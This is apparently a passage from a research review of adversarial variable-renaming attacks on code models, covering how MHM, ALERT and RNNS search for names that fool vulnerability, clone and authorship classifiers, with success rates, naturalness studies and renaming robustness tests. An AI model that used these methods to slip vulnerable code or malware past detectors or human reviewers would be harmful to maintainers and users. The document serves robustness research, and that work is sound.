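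Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the wrong labels a total of 10%. MHM proposes renaming `count` to `buf`, which raises the correct label to 94% and lowers the wrong ones to 6%, so α = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. MHM then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.45, which is below 0.6, it keeps `buf`, even though the change makes the attacker's position worse. If it draws 0.8, it goes back to `count`. Suppose it keeps `buf` and next proposes renaming `i` to `argc`, which lowers the correct label from 94% to 70%. The ratio is now 0.30 / 0.06 = 5, but α is capped at 1, so MHM accepts the change whatever number it draws. MHM has found an adversarial example when the model gives an accepted program a wrong label.

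Accepting some setbacks helps when no single renaming improves matters but two together would. But MHM accepts them more readily as the attack advances. It accepts a rise in confidence from 90% to 94% only 60% of the time, but a rise from 60% to 64% 90% of the time (0.36 / 0.40). It therefore easily loses progress when it is close to success.

The formula comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a complicated probability distribution. The full algorithm also corrects for how likely the search is to propose the reverse change. MHM leaves out this correction, on the assumption that both directions are about equally likely.

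Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on classifiers that predict which of 104 programming exercises a C or C++ program solves. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs per model. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of them against an LSTM, an older type of network that processes code as a sequence, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which processes the syntax tree. ASTNN was more vulnerable even though it was more accurate on ordinary programs, at 98.2% against 92.9% for the LSTM. In one case, MHM renamed `sushu`, the Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters, to `maxindex`, and the model misclassified the program.

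They also tried an attack designed for English text, which replaces words without regard to the rules of a programming language. It misled the LSTM 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of those programs were still valid code.

### Candidates from a model that fills in blanks

MHM's vocabulary contains many names that don't suit the program. In a short C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) wanted names that a programmer might have chosen. Their attack, ALERT, renamed the same variable to `queue`.

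ALERT gets candidate names from a masked language model such as CodeBERT, which is trained to guess hidden tokens from the surrounding text. It splits a name such as `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`, and the model generates replacements for each piece that fit the context. ALERT joins these into new names and compares their vectors with those of the original. For each place where the variable occurs, it keeps the 30 most similar of 60 candidates. It then merges the lists and removes keywords and invalid names.

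None of this requires querying the model under attack. However, Yang and colleagues generated names with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, the same public models on which the classifiers they attacked were built. An attacker who didn't know which model a classifier was built on might do less well.

ALERT then decides which variable to change first. It replaces one occurrence of a variable with an "unknown" symbol and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. It does this for each occurrence and adds up the results:

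importance = Σᵢ ( M(c)[y] − M(c without token i)[y] )

Here M(c)[y] is the model's probability for the correct label y of program c, and the sum runs over every place i where the variable occurs. If a variable occurs in three places and the probability falls by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, its importance is 0.08. A variable that matters little in any one place can still rank high if it occurs often.

ALERT starts with a greedy search. It tries every candidate name for the most important variable, and the attack ends if one of them changes the label. Otherwise, ALERT keeps the name that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next variable. This is fast, but it fixes each name before trying the next variable, so it can miss combinations of names that would change the label.

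If the greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of partial solutions and recombines them. Each solution is a list such as "`a` becomes `x`, `b` stays, `c` becomes `z`". The first generation has one solution per variable, which renames only that variable, using the best name the greedy search found for it. To produce a new solution, ALERT either joins the first part of one list to the last part of another (70% of the time) or changes one name at random. It makes 64 new solutions per round and keeps those that lower the correct label's probability the most. It runs five rounds per variable, with a minimum of ten rounds in total, so a function with five variables can require up to 25 × 64 = 1,600 further queries.

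Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on three tasks: vulnerability detection (predicting whether a C function has a security flaw), clone detection (predicting whether two Java methods do the same thing), and authorship attribution (predicting which of about 70 programmers wrote a Python file). GraphCodeBERT resembles CodeBERT, but its training also covers how values pass from one variable to another. For comparison, the researchers ran MHM with ALERT's candidate names instead of MHM's own. The table gives attack success rates.

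| Task | Model | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
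| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

All three columns use the same source of names, so the differences come from the search. The greedy part accounts for most of ALERT's lead over MHM and needed 83% fewer queries than MHM, while the full attack needed 50% fewer. The authorship figures are rough because the test set had only 132 programs.

### Searching near names that have worked

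ALERT's candidates are all close to the original name, which limits what it can find. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger list of variable names from real code. Testing them all would take too many queries, so the paper's attack, RNNS, predicts which ones are worth testing.

It does so with a separate encoder that turns every name into a vector, so that similar names lie close together. Suppose the best name so far has the vector E(current), and the best name before that had the vector E(previous). The step from one to the other lowered the model's confidence, so RNNS guesses that a further step in the same direction will lower it again. It blends the latest step with the earlier ones,

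Δ_new = (1 − a) · Δ_old + a · (E(current) − E(previous))

with a = 0.2, and computes a search seed, E(current) + Δ_new. With two-dimensional vectors, if the best name moved from (1, 0) to (2, 1) in the first step, Δ_new is 0.2 · (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2), and the seed is (2.2, 1.2). RNNS then takes the 60 names closest to the seed and tries each one on the model. The seed does a similar job to a gradient, but it comes from the record of earlier queries.

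RNNS repeats this for up to six rounds per variable. By default, it considers only names whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the original name's vector and whose lengths differ from the original's by fewer than four characters. To order the variables, it tries 16 short fixed names in place of each one and starts with the variable for which the model's probabilities vary most.

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers based on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, a transformer that can also generate code. They used ALERT's three tasks and three collections of solutions to programming problems, where the model says which problem a program solves. Averaging their success rates over the three models gives the following:

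| Task | MHM | ALERT | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 29% | 23% | 42% |
| Vulnerability detection | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Authorship attribution | 69% | 53% | 75% |
| Java250 (problem solved) | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Python800 (problem solved) | 49% | 54% | 73% |
| C1000 (problem solved) | 47% | 51% | 68% |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 combinations of task and model. It also used the fewest queries on average, about 730 per program, compared with 790 for MHM and 1,020 for ALERT. Its successful attacks changed fewer variables, about 3.6 on average, compared with 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT. In one Java program, RNNS only had to rename `b` to `h`, while ALERT renamed two variables and MHM renamed almost all of them.

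All these figures are for non-targeted attacks. When Zhang and colleagues used RNNS to target one chosen wrong author out of 66, the attack succeeded against CodeBERT 6.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when any wrong author counted as success.

The models attacked in studies from 2020 to 2023 are now outdated. They were small, and each was trained for a single task, unlike the large language models that most programmers use today. The attack methods from those studies are still the standard baselines for newer attacks.

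### Which design choices matter

MHM did worse than ALERT in every earlier test, where it used ALERT's names, but slightly better on average in the RNNS tests, where it used its own vocabulary. The change is largest for authorship attribution with CodeBERT, where MHM's success rate was 19% with ALERT's names and 65% with its own. ALERT's rate was nearly the same in both studies (36% and 35%), so the choice of names is the most likely reason MHM improved.

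*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with other attacks. WIR-Random ranks variables much as ALERT does, by hiding them, but then picks new names at random. ACCENT picks names whose vectors are similar to the original's. Neither attack revisits a variable after renaming it. The study attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT (which reads code from left to right) and PLBART (which, like CodeT5, has separate parts for reading and writing). The table shows averages over these models for clone and vulnerability detection.

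| Attack | Where new names come from | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random choice | 41% | 2,131 |
| ACCENT | Similar vectors | 31% | 213 |
| WIR-Random | Random choice | 26% | 265 |
| ALERT | Masked language model | 9% | 2,586 |

WIR-Random succeeded far more often than ALERT, with a tenth of the queries and a simpler search. Du and colleagues conclude that higher success generally takes more queries, but ALERT is a clear exception. A failed attempt uses every query it is allowed, so an attack that often fails also has a high average query count.

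Du and colleagues also tested whether a variable's position in the program matters. They let MHM rename up to three identifiers, all from one type of statement. In clone detection, it succeeded 26% of the time when renaming identifiers from `for` loops and 11% when renaming those from `return` statements. Part of the difference may be that a `return` statement rarely contains three names. Their own attack, BeamAttack, starts with the most promising statements and keeps several partial solutions at once. Using the same kind of candidates as ALERT, it raised the success rate against CodeBERT from 14% to 22% in clone detection, but only from 4% to 5% in vulnerability detection.

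The most systematic comparison is *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, by Wen, Hu and colleagues, which appeared in print in January 2026. They split the attacks into components and recombined them, using seven search methods and three kinds of candidate list. The first list contains names made of random letters, such as `IXSfZ`. The second is ALERT's. The third, which they call code-based, also comes from a masked language model, but its names are ranked by how little they change the embedding of the whole program. The table shows average success rates for five of the search methods over four tasks and three models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5).

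| Search method | Random letters | ALERT's list | Code-based list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.7% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Greedy, with RNNS's ranking of variables | 45.6% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Beam (greedy, but keeps the two best versions) | 47.1% | 46.1% | 52.3% |
| Genetic | 53.2% | 49.3% | 53.5% |
| MHM | 45.6% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

Random letters with no guided search succeeded 26% of the time, so searching helps a great deal. The choice of search matters less, except that MHM did poorly with the two lists of plausible names. With ALERT's list, the genetic algorithm gained four percentage points over the greedy search but needed six times as many queries. Wen and colleagues recommend the greedy search when queries are limited.

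The code-based list did better than ALERT's with every search method in the table except MHM. But it also had up to 90 names per variable instead of 30, and Wen and colleagues did not test the two lists at equal length, so the better ranking may explain only part of the improvement.

The best list also depends on the task. With a greedy search, random letters succeeded 59% of the time when the model classified programs by the problem they solve, compared with 52% for ALERT's list. In clone detection, random letters succeeded less than 4% of the time, compared with 15% for ALERT's list.

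The order in which the attack renamed variables made hardly any difference. A beam search that renamed them in random order was within about two percentage points of every other ordering, but needed 17% more queries than ALERT's ranking. Recalculating the ranking after each change gained about one percentage point but could triple the number of queries.

Wen and colleagues got their highest average, 61.4%, by combining the genetic algorithm with the RNNS version of the greedy search. ALERT's combination of greedy and genetic search reached 53.4% with the same code-based list. Replacing RNNS with a beam search gave 60.6%, so the result doesn't show that RNNS works especially well with the genetic algorithm. The new combinations run two separate searches, whereas ALERT's genetic search starts from what its greedy search found and may get stuck in the same place. Wen and colleagues' version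 of RNNS left out its main idea, the search seed, and kept only the way it ranks variables.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models. Programs that fooled one of the three models fooled another about a quarter to a third of the time. Some also misled GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, when it judged whether two programs had the same author. One attack succeeded as much as 49% of the time, but the researchers sampled only ten programs for each attack and source model.

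Newer attacks often combine renaming with other changes. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites the program's structure, for example by turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. It succeeded 75% to 97% of the time against nine vulnerability detectors, on average 26 percentage points more often than ALERT.

### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection was 53.62% in the original paper, 52.29% in the RNNS tests, 78.35% in the HogVul tests, and 4.23% in the tests by Du and colleagues. The attack and the model have the same names in all four papers, but the experiments differ in ways that can easily change the success rate more than switching to another attack would.

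The first three papers used Devign, a collection of C functions from real projects, but apparently in different versions. Yang, Shi and colleagues had about 27,000 functions, while the HogVul paper reports more than 48,000. Du and colleagues used OWASP, a set of Java programs written to test security tools. CodeBERT was 98.70% accurate on OWASP but only 63.76% on Devign in the original ALERT tests, not much better than guessing between two labels. Many of its correct answers on Devign probably had narrow margins, so a small change could reverse them.

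Success rates also don't show this difference in accuracy, because these studies, like the DAMP tests, count only programs that the model first classifies correctly. The rates are therefore percentages of different groups of programs, even for two models tested on the same data. If ALERT changes 53.62% of the correct answers on Devign, accuracy falls from about 64% to 30%. On OWASP, it falls from 98.7% to 94.5%.

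Query budgets also differ. Yang, Shi and colleagues stopped MHM after 100 rounds, while ALERT's genetic search runs for more rounds when a program has more variables, and RNNS runs six rounds for each variable. These papers mostly report each attack's successes at its own stopping point, but a fair comparison would count them after the same number of queries for every attack.

Even the query counts may not be comparable between studies. Wen and colleagues report an average of about 25,000 queries for a greedy search with ALERT's list, whereas the whole of ALERT used around 1,000 in the RNNS tests. If a greedy search tries 30 names for each occurrence of a variable, a program would need more than 800 occurrences to require 25,000 queries. Their count probably measures something other than queries per program, so it is useful only for comparing attacks within their study.

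Limits on the candidate names can matter as much as the search method. When Zhang and colleagues removed RNNS's limits on name length and similarity, its success rate against CodeBERT in authorship attribution rose from 73% to 92%, and the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448. An attack restricted to plausible names can therefore have a lower success rate than an unrestricted one, even if its search is better.

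As with the GGNN, a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In 2022, ALERT succeeded only 8% of the time against GraphCodeBERT in clone detection. In the RNNS tests, ALERT and MHM each succeeded about 10% of the time, while RNNS succeeded 41% of the time against the same classifier.

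## Whether renamed programs look natural to people

Anyone reading a program can see a new variable name, whereas people may not notice a tiny change to every pixel of a photograph. A programmer reviewing the sorting method from the DAMP tests would see `ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1]` and might ask what a "ttype" is. Yang and colleagues designed ALERT with such reviewers in mind. They cite an earlier study of Eclipse and Mozilla, two large open-source projects, which found that 21.7% of patches failed review because of bad names or breaches of coding conventions. An attacker who wants to get vulnerable code into a project like these has to fool the reviewers as well as the model.

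### Valid code, unchanged behaviour and plausible names

Papers often treat three separate requirements for a renamed program as one. The program must compile, which most programs from the English-text attack in the MHM tests did not. It must also behave as before, and a constructor line that becomes `x = x` compiles but changes the behavior. Finally, its names must look like ones a programmer would write, unlike `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which MHM substituted for `buffer`.

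Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, studied models that repair bugs in Java programs. They checked whether the altered programs looked natural separately from whether they behaved the same. To check behaviour, they ran each project's tests on the altered program and confirmed that the same tests passed and failed. This is good evidence that behaviour was unchanged, but not proof, because tests cover only some inputs.

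To define naturalness, researchers in one study interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what the word meant. The researchers used the interviews to derive the rule that a change is unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions.

Ten developers then applied the rule to 1,098 changes, with five of them rating each change. Of these changes, 854 were renamings that either cut a name down to its first letter (`data` to `d`) or used a suggestion from CodeBERT. At least four of the five raters found 61% of the renamings natural and 16% unnatural, and they were split on the other 23%. One of CodeBERT's unnatural suggestions was to rename `v` to `V`, although Java variables normally start with a lower-case letter.

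Agreement among the raters over all the changes was only fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Le-Cong and colleagues also didn't choose these renamings for their ability to fool a model. An attack keeps only the names that cause errors, and those may well be stranger.

### ALERT's user study

Yang and colleagues asked four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience to rate three altered versions of each of 100 short C functions. ALERT produced one version, MHM another, and MHM with ALERT's candidate names the third. The participants saw the original beside each version, with the changed names highlighted, but didn't know which attack had produced it. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

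ALERT averaged 3.95 for naturalness. The paper gives MHM's average as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results, but either way the participants found its names unnatural. When MHM chose from ALERT's candidate names, it scored only slightly below ALERT, so the improvement came mostly from the candidate names rather than from how ALERT searches them.

The statement covers both naturalness and meaning, so a participant could agree with one half and not the other. For example, `queue` is a natural variable name, but it does not mean quite the same as `buffer`. The study also doesn't show whether anyone would notice the names during a code review, where nothing is highlighted and the reviewer may never have seen the original.

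### A language model as the judge

Human ratings are expensive. Le-Cong and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about 60 working hours and $800, so they also tried an automatic measure based on cross-entropy:

H = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives each of a program's n tokens, based on the tokens before it. The formula gives a higher value when the code is harder to predict. Le-Cong and colleagues compared the value before and after each change so that code that was already odd would not distort the result. Their measure had an AUC of 0.7, meaning it would rank a random natural change above a random unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

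Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, instead asked GPT-4 to rate successful adversarial examples from four attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. They asked it to score each example from 1 (very unnatural) to 5, based on whether each new name suited the variable's role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. The table shows the average score, the share of examples that scored 1 or 2 in each task (averaged over the three models), and how often GPT-4's score exactly matched that of human raters.

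| Attack | Average score | Clone detection: 1 or 2 | Code summarisation: 1 or 2 | Vulnerability detection: 1 or 2 | Same score as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 1.94 | 91.5% | 73.6% | 90.6% | 49% |
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 86.2% | 55.7% | 84.2% | 57% |
| MHM | 1.16 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 86% |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 82% |

GPT-4 also rated ALERT's names as more natural than MHM's, but it gave ALERT's names a far lower score than the participants in ALERT's study did (1.94 versus 3.95). The two studies used different programs and questions. ALERT's participants also rated only short functions, and a name may look worse in a longer program with more clues to the variable's role.

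Mu and colleagues had six programmers rate the same examples that GPT-4 rated. For ALERT, the two scores matched exactly 49% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. These figures overstate the agreement because the scores are bunched together. A rater who gave every ALERT example a 2 without reading it would match GPT-4 about 44% of the time and come within one point more than 90% of the time. The paper also cites a Mann-Whitney test with p below 0.05 as a sign of agreement, but such a result normally means the two sets of scores differ.

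Mu and colleagues provide better evidence with a smaller model that they trained to imitate GPT-4's scores. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the human scores over all four attacks. A language model can therefore predict fairly well which names people will find odd, though part of the correlation may come from separating random names from plausible ones, which is the easy part of the task. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.03), perhaps because Mu and colleagues computed it for the altered program alone, without comparing it with the original.

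According to the paper's abstract, over 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT are "detectable". However, GPT-4's prompt included the original program and identified which version was adversarial. A real detector would have only one program and no such hint. The smaller model gave 4% to 9% of unaltered programs a score of 2 or lower, depending on the task. If one program in a thousand were an attack, a detector with that threshold would raise about 40 to 95 false alarms for every attack it could catch.

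### What misleading names do to readers

A name can look natural and still mislead readers. Avidan and Feitelson (2017) showed programmers real functions with either their original variable names or names changed to `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), some of the original names proved worse than the meaningless letters, although the developers who chose them presumably didn't mean to mislead anyone. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) attributes this to misleading names, which can cause readers to misunderstand a program. It also found that developers choose very different names for the same thing, so an unexpected name is weak evidence of an attack.

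Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of misleading names in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to work out what 12 short Python or JavaScript functions would return for a given input, without running them. Some students saw a function with its original variable names, others saw it with placeholders such as `var_bc5a` or with misleading names, and further versions had altered control flow. The misleading names came from unrelated real code, and all the names in a function came from the same subject area so that they would seem to belong together. For example, a function for computing a number sequence became `smoothArea`, and its parameter `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

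Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same 20 functions to seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 21 prompts. Five models got less than a quarter of the answers right on every version, too few to show much about the effect of names. The table compares the students with the other two models.

| Who answered | Language | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
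|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | JavaScript | 43% | 21% | 26% |
| Students | Python | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | JavaScript | 58% | 58% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Python | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| SmolLM3-3B | JavaScript | 40% | 45% | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Python | 50% | 43% | 42% |

Across both languages, placeholders made almost no difference to the two models, but misleading names lowered each model's accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points. The students' accuracy barely changed overall, from 40.5% with the original names to 38.0% with misleading ones, because it fell sharply in JavaScript but rose in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names may have led students to guess wrong, but each student figure is based on only about 60 answers, so the rise could easily be chance. Another weakness is that the misleading version changed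 the names of both the function and its variables, whereas every other version called the function `myFunct`.

When names were misleading, students took longer to reach correct answers than wrong ones in both languages, whereas in most other versions correct answers were quicker. Nguyen and colleagues infer that students who answered fast had trusted the names and were confidently wrong, while those who slowed down traced what the code did. This is plausible, but the study didn't ask students how confident they were, and a fast wrong answer can also be a guess.

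### Whether models misread with confidence

Le and colleagues looked for the same error in nine models, using a second set of 50 problems. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's answer, and counted a wrong answer as confident if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean for that model and prompt. They then examined two possible causes of such errors: how much further the misleading names were in meaning from the originals than placeholders were, and how much of the model's uncertainty fell on names as it wrote its answer.

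When both factors were low, 4.95% of answers were confident errors. When both were in the top fifth, 10.00% were, and accuracy fell from 32% to 21%. Le and colleagues conclude that misleading names cause confident errors only when the two factors occur together. Their figures support this only weakly, because the 10.00% is 8 answers out of 80 and uncertainty about names alone raised the share to 8.44%. The fall in accuracy is clearer.

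Misleading names also didn't generally raise the models' confidence in their wrong answers. Compared with placeholders, they raised it on 24 of the 50 problems and lowered it on 26. The models therefore don't consistently reproduce the error that Nguyen and colleagues inferred in students. They also don't behave like the most experienced students, who did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original ones (40%), perhaps because the odd names made them more cautious. These models are all tiny by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

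### Whether unnatural examples matter

Le-Cong and colleagues argue that robustness tests should concentrate on natural changes. They accept that unnatural changes expose weaknesses, but think testing with them leads developers to spend time on errors that rarely occur in practice. Unnatural changes can also distort comparisons between tools. The relative robustness of the seven repair tools the team tested shifted considerably when unnatural changes were left out.

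However, leaving them out did not make the tools robust. Natural changes alone altered the quality of the tools' repairs for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the tool, though sometimes for the better. They also accounted for 52.4% of the altered programs that changed a result. These figures include some changes other than renaming, but they suggest that odd names are not the main reason models fail such tests.

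Unnatural examples can be worth keeping because they show what a model relies on, whether or not anyone would notice the change. If a classifier gives a different answer because `array` has been renamed `ttypes`, its original answer was not based on what the method does. But a strange name can change more than the meaning. Yang and colleagues point out that CodeBERT splits a very long name into many tokens, which may affect the prediction whatever the words are. An error after renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` is therefore weaker evidence that the model relied on the word `buffer` than an error after renaming it to `queue`.

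Natural-looking names matter a great deal in a patch that a maintainer has to approve, but much less when a malware scanner processes thousands of files without human review. In the scanner's case, the attacker wrote the whole program and can call the variables anything. Le and colleagues warn that malware authors could pick harmless-looking names to mislead analysis tools based on language models. Even gibberish names may not stand out in malware scanning, because developers often shorten or scramble the names in legitimate software before release.

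## Fixed renaming tests on recent embedding and language models

The attacks described so far try many names and keep the ones that cause errors. A fixed renaming test instead follows a rule chosen in advance, such as calling the first variable `var0` and the second `var1`. Researchers apply the rule to every program in a benchmark and compare the model's scores before and after. Because the new names don't depend on the model's output, the change in score measures how much the model ordinarily relies on names. An attacker who searches for harmful names may do much more damage, as the tests on the GGNN showed.

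Fixed tests need only one extra run per program for each rule, so they are practical for commercial models that charge for every query. The choice of rule matters because placeholders and random letters only remove information, while misleading names also add false information. Most of these tests rename functions as well as variables, and some also rename types, so their results overstate what an attacker could achieve by renaming variables alone.

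### Searching for C and C++ functions in English

In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested code search models on 1,245 functions from 45 C and C++ projects. Each function has an English description, and the model ranks the functions by how well they fit a given description. Language models wrote the descriptions and were instructed not to mention any identifiers. The results were similar on a smaller set of descriptions written by software engineers.

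The main measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a model for putting the right answer near the top of its list. When a description has only one right function and the model ranks it at position r, the score for that description is

100 / log₂(r + 1)

This gives 100 points for first place, 63 for second, 50 for third and 29 for tenth. The model's NDCG is the average over all descriptions.

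The researchers ran each search three times: with the original identifiers, with placeholders such as `func_a` and `class_d`, and with random strings. They renamed functions, types and macros as well as variables. The table shows NDCG for functions that use only the standard library and for functions that also use types defined elsewhere in their project. OpenAI's model is a general-purpose text embedding and Voyage-code-3 is a commercial code embedding, both from 2024.

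| Model | Standard library only: original | Placeholders | Random | Custom types: original | Placeholders | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 64.54 | 46.44 | 34.96 | 52.97 | 19.15 | 14.42 |
| OpenAI | 83.57 | 74.82 | 66.60 | 85.87 | 44.20 | 32.45 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 88.61 | 87.46 | 77.05 | 93.61 | 73.37 | 55.27 |
| OASIS | 89.08 | 87.13 | 82.33 | 91.11 | 74.79 | 67.20 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 88.99 | 87.56 | 83.85 | 94.06 | 81.09 | 75.22 |

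On functions that use only the standard library, the three best models lost no more than two points when placeholders replaced the original names. But for descriptions of functions that use custom types, OpenAI's model put the right function first 72% of the time with the original names, 25% with placeholders and 19% with random strings.

BM25, a standard keyword search, scored only 17.83 on the functions with custom types, even when the functions kept their original names, because the descriptions don't use the identifiers. The embedding models must therefore have connected names with descriptions that use different words.

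Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on names rather than on what the code does. This is only partly fair, because renaming can remove information that no reader could recover. For example, a function that returns `img->width * img->height` might return `var_a->var_b * var_a->var_c` after renaming, which could just as well be a price times a quantity. The language models that wrote the descriptions also saw the definitions of the custom types, so a description may mention things that the renamed function no longer shows. But with placeholder names, Voyage-code-3 scored 37 points higher than OpenAI's model on the same functions, so much of the OpenAI model's loss was avoidable.

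Results were similar for functions that call other functions from their project. Even when the code of these helper functions was included, replacing names with placeholders lowered the score of OpenAI's model from 83.80 to 34.80 and that of Voyage-code-3 from 89.13 to 63.90.

Random strings usually lowered scores more than placeholders did. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because placeholders such as `func_a` and `class_d` still show what kind of thing they name. However, Voyage-code-3 did slightly better with random strings than with placeholders on the functions with helpers (66.40 against 63.90), so the explanation may not hold for every model.

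### Why some embeddings depend less on names

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, offer a partial explanation for the gap between OpenAI's model and Voyage-code-3. They edited programs without changing their behaviour and measured how far the embeddings moved, using

(1 − cosine similarity) × 100

One type of edit changed local names, layout and comments together. The largest of these edits moved embeddings from OpenAI's large model by 13.8 on average and those from Voyage-code-3 by 5.1.

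The two models also differ in which programs they place close together. For 98.5% of programs, Voyage-code-3's ten nearest matches in other languages included a solution to the same problem. When the search was for other programs by the same author, it succeeded 47% of the time. OpenAI's model succeeded 50% of the time for the same problem and 95% for the same author. Naming habits help identify an author, so an embedding that is good at finding authors probably retains a lot of information about names. Across the study's 14 models, those that were better at one kind of search tended to be worse at the other (a correlation of −0.93).

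A model whose embeddings move little under renaming can still be poor at search. Renaming moved the embeddings of OpenAI's older model Ada-002 by only 4.8, but the model found a solution to the same problem just 50% of the time. Search depends on how far a program moves compared with its distance from other programs, and Ada-002 may place all programs close together.

### Searching with code instead of English

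In *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026) tested 17 models on searches that use code as the query. They describe the best models as robust to changes in style, comments and identifiers. This seems to contradict CLARC, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

The renaming test used solutions to programming problems in Java and Python. Given one solution, the model had to find the 299 others to the same problem among about 75,000 programs. The score, Precision@50, is the share of the top 50 results that solve the right problem. A model can therefore score 100% by finding the 50 easiest solutions and missing the other 249. In CLARC, by contrast, each standard-library or custom-type description has only one right answer.

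Names also matter more when the query is in English. In CLARC, they are often the only English in the code, so they are the most direct link to the description. By contrast, two solutions to the same programming problem can have similar loops, calculations and constants even if they share no names.

The most important difference is that a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, rewrote the programs in a cleaner style and added explanatory comments before the renaming. The researchers then made three versions of the rewritten code: one without the comments, one with every identifier replaced by `v1`, `v2` and so on, and one with both changes. The version with only the names replaced still had comments explaining in English what the code did, so a model could still get much of the information the names had carried. The version with both changes gave the worst results of the four rewrites.

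Removing only the comments lowered the Java score of CodeXEmbed, one of the strongest models, from 87% to 72%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the best models are robust to changes in comments. Names also still helped on Java. When the query and the collection had the same treatment, rewritten code that kept its original names consistently did better than rewritten code that used `v1` and `v2`.

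Renaming both sides can make a search easier. If two programmers call the same counter `i` and `position`, numbering the names in order of appearance may turn both into `v3`. For Code Llama, a weaker model, the version without names or comments scored higher than the original Java code. An attacker would normally control only one side and have no reason to make the two programs look more alike.

Venuta and colleagues ran these rewriting tests on only three models: CodeXEmbed, Code Llama and Nomic-embed-code. Of these, only Nomic-embed-code also appears in CLARC, where random names lowered its score on functions with custom types from 93.61 to 55.27.

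Another part of their benchmark seems closer to a pure renaming test, with pairs of Java methods that differ only in their identifiers, constant values, layout and comments. Every model scored 98%, including CodeBERT, which renaming attacks fool easily, so the task is evidently too easy to separate good models from bad ones.

### Missing names and misleading names

CLARC only removes information. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when names point to the wrong answer. Their test, Face/Off, gives each program three new sets of names:

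- similar names, which CodeBERT's embeddings place close to the originals
- placeholders, such as `func0` and `var0`
- misleading names, taken from a randomly chosen "donor" program and assigned in order of appearance, so that functions get function names and variables get variable names

Face/Off normally renames only identifiers that the program defines and leaves calls to outside code unchanged. The researchers confirmed that the renaming changed only the names in the syntax tree.

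In one task, models searched for code using English descriptions. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average score across searches. A search scores 100 if the right program comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if third, and so on.

| Model | Original | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
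| OpenAI Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |

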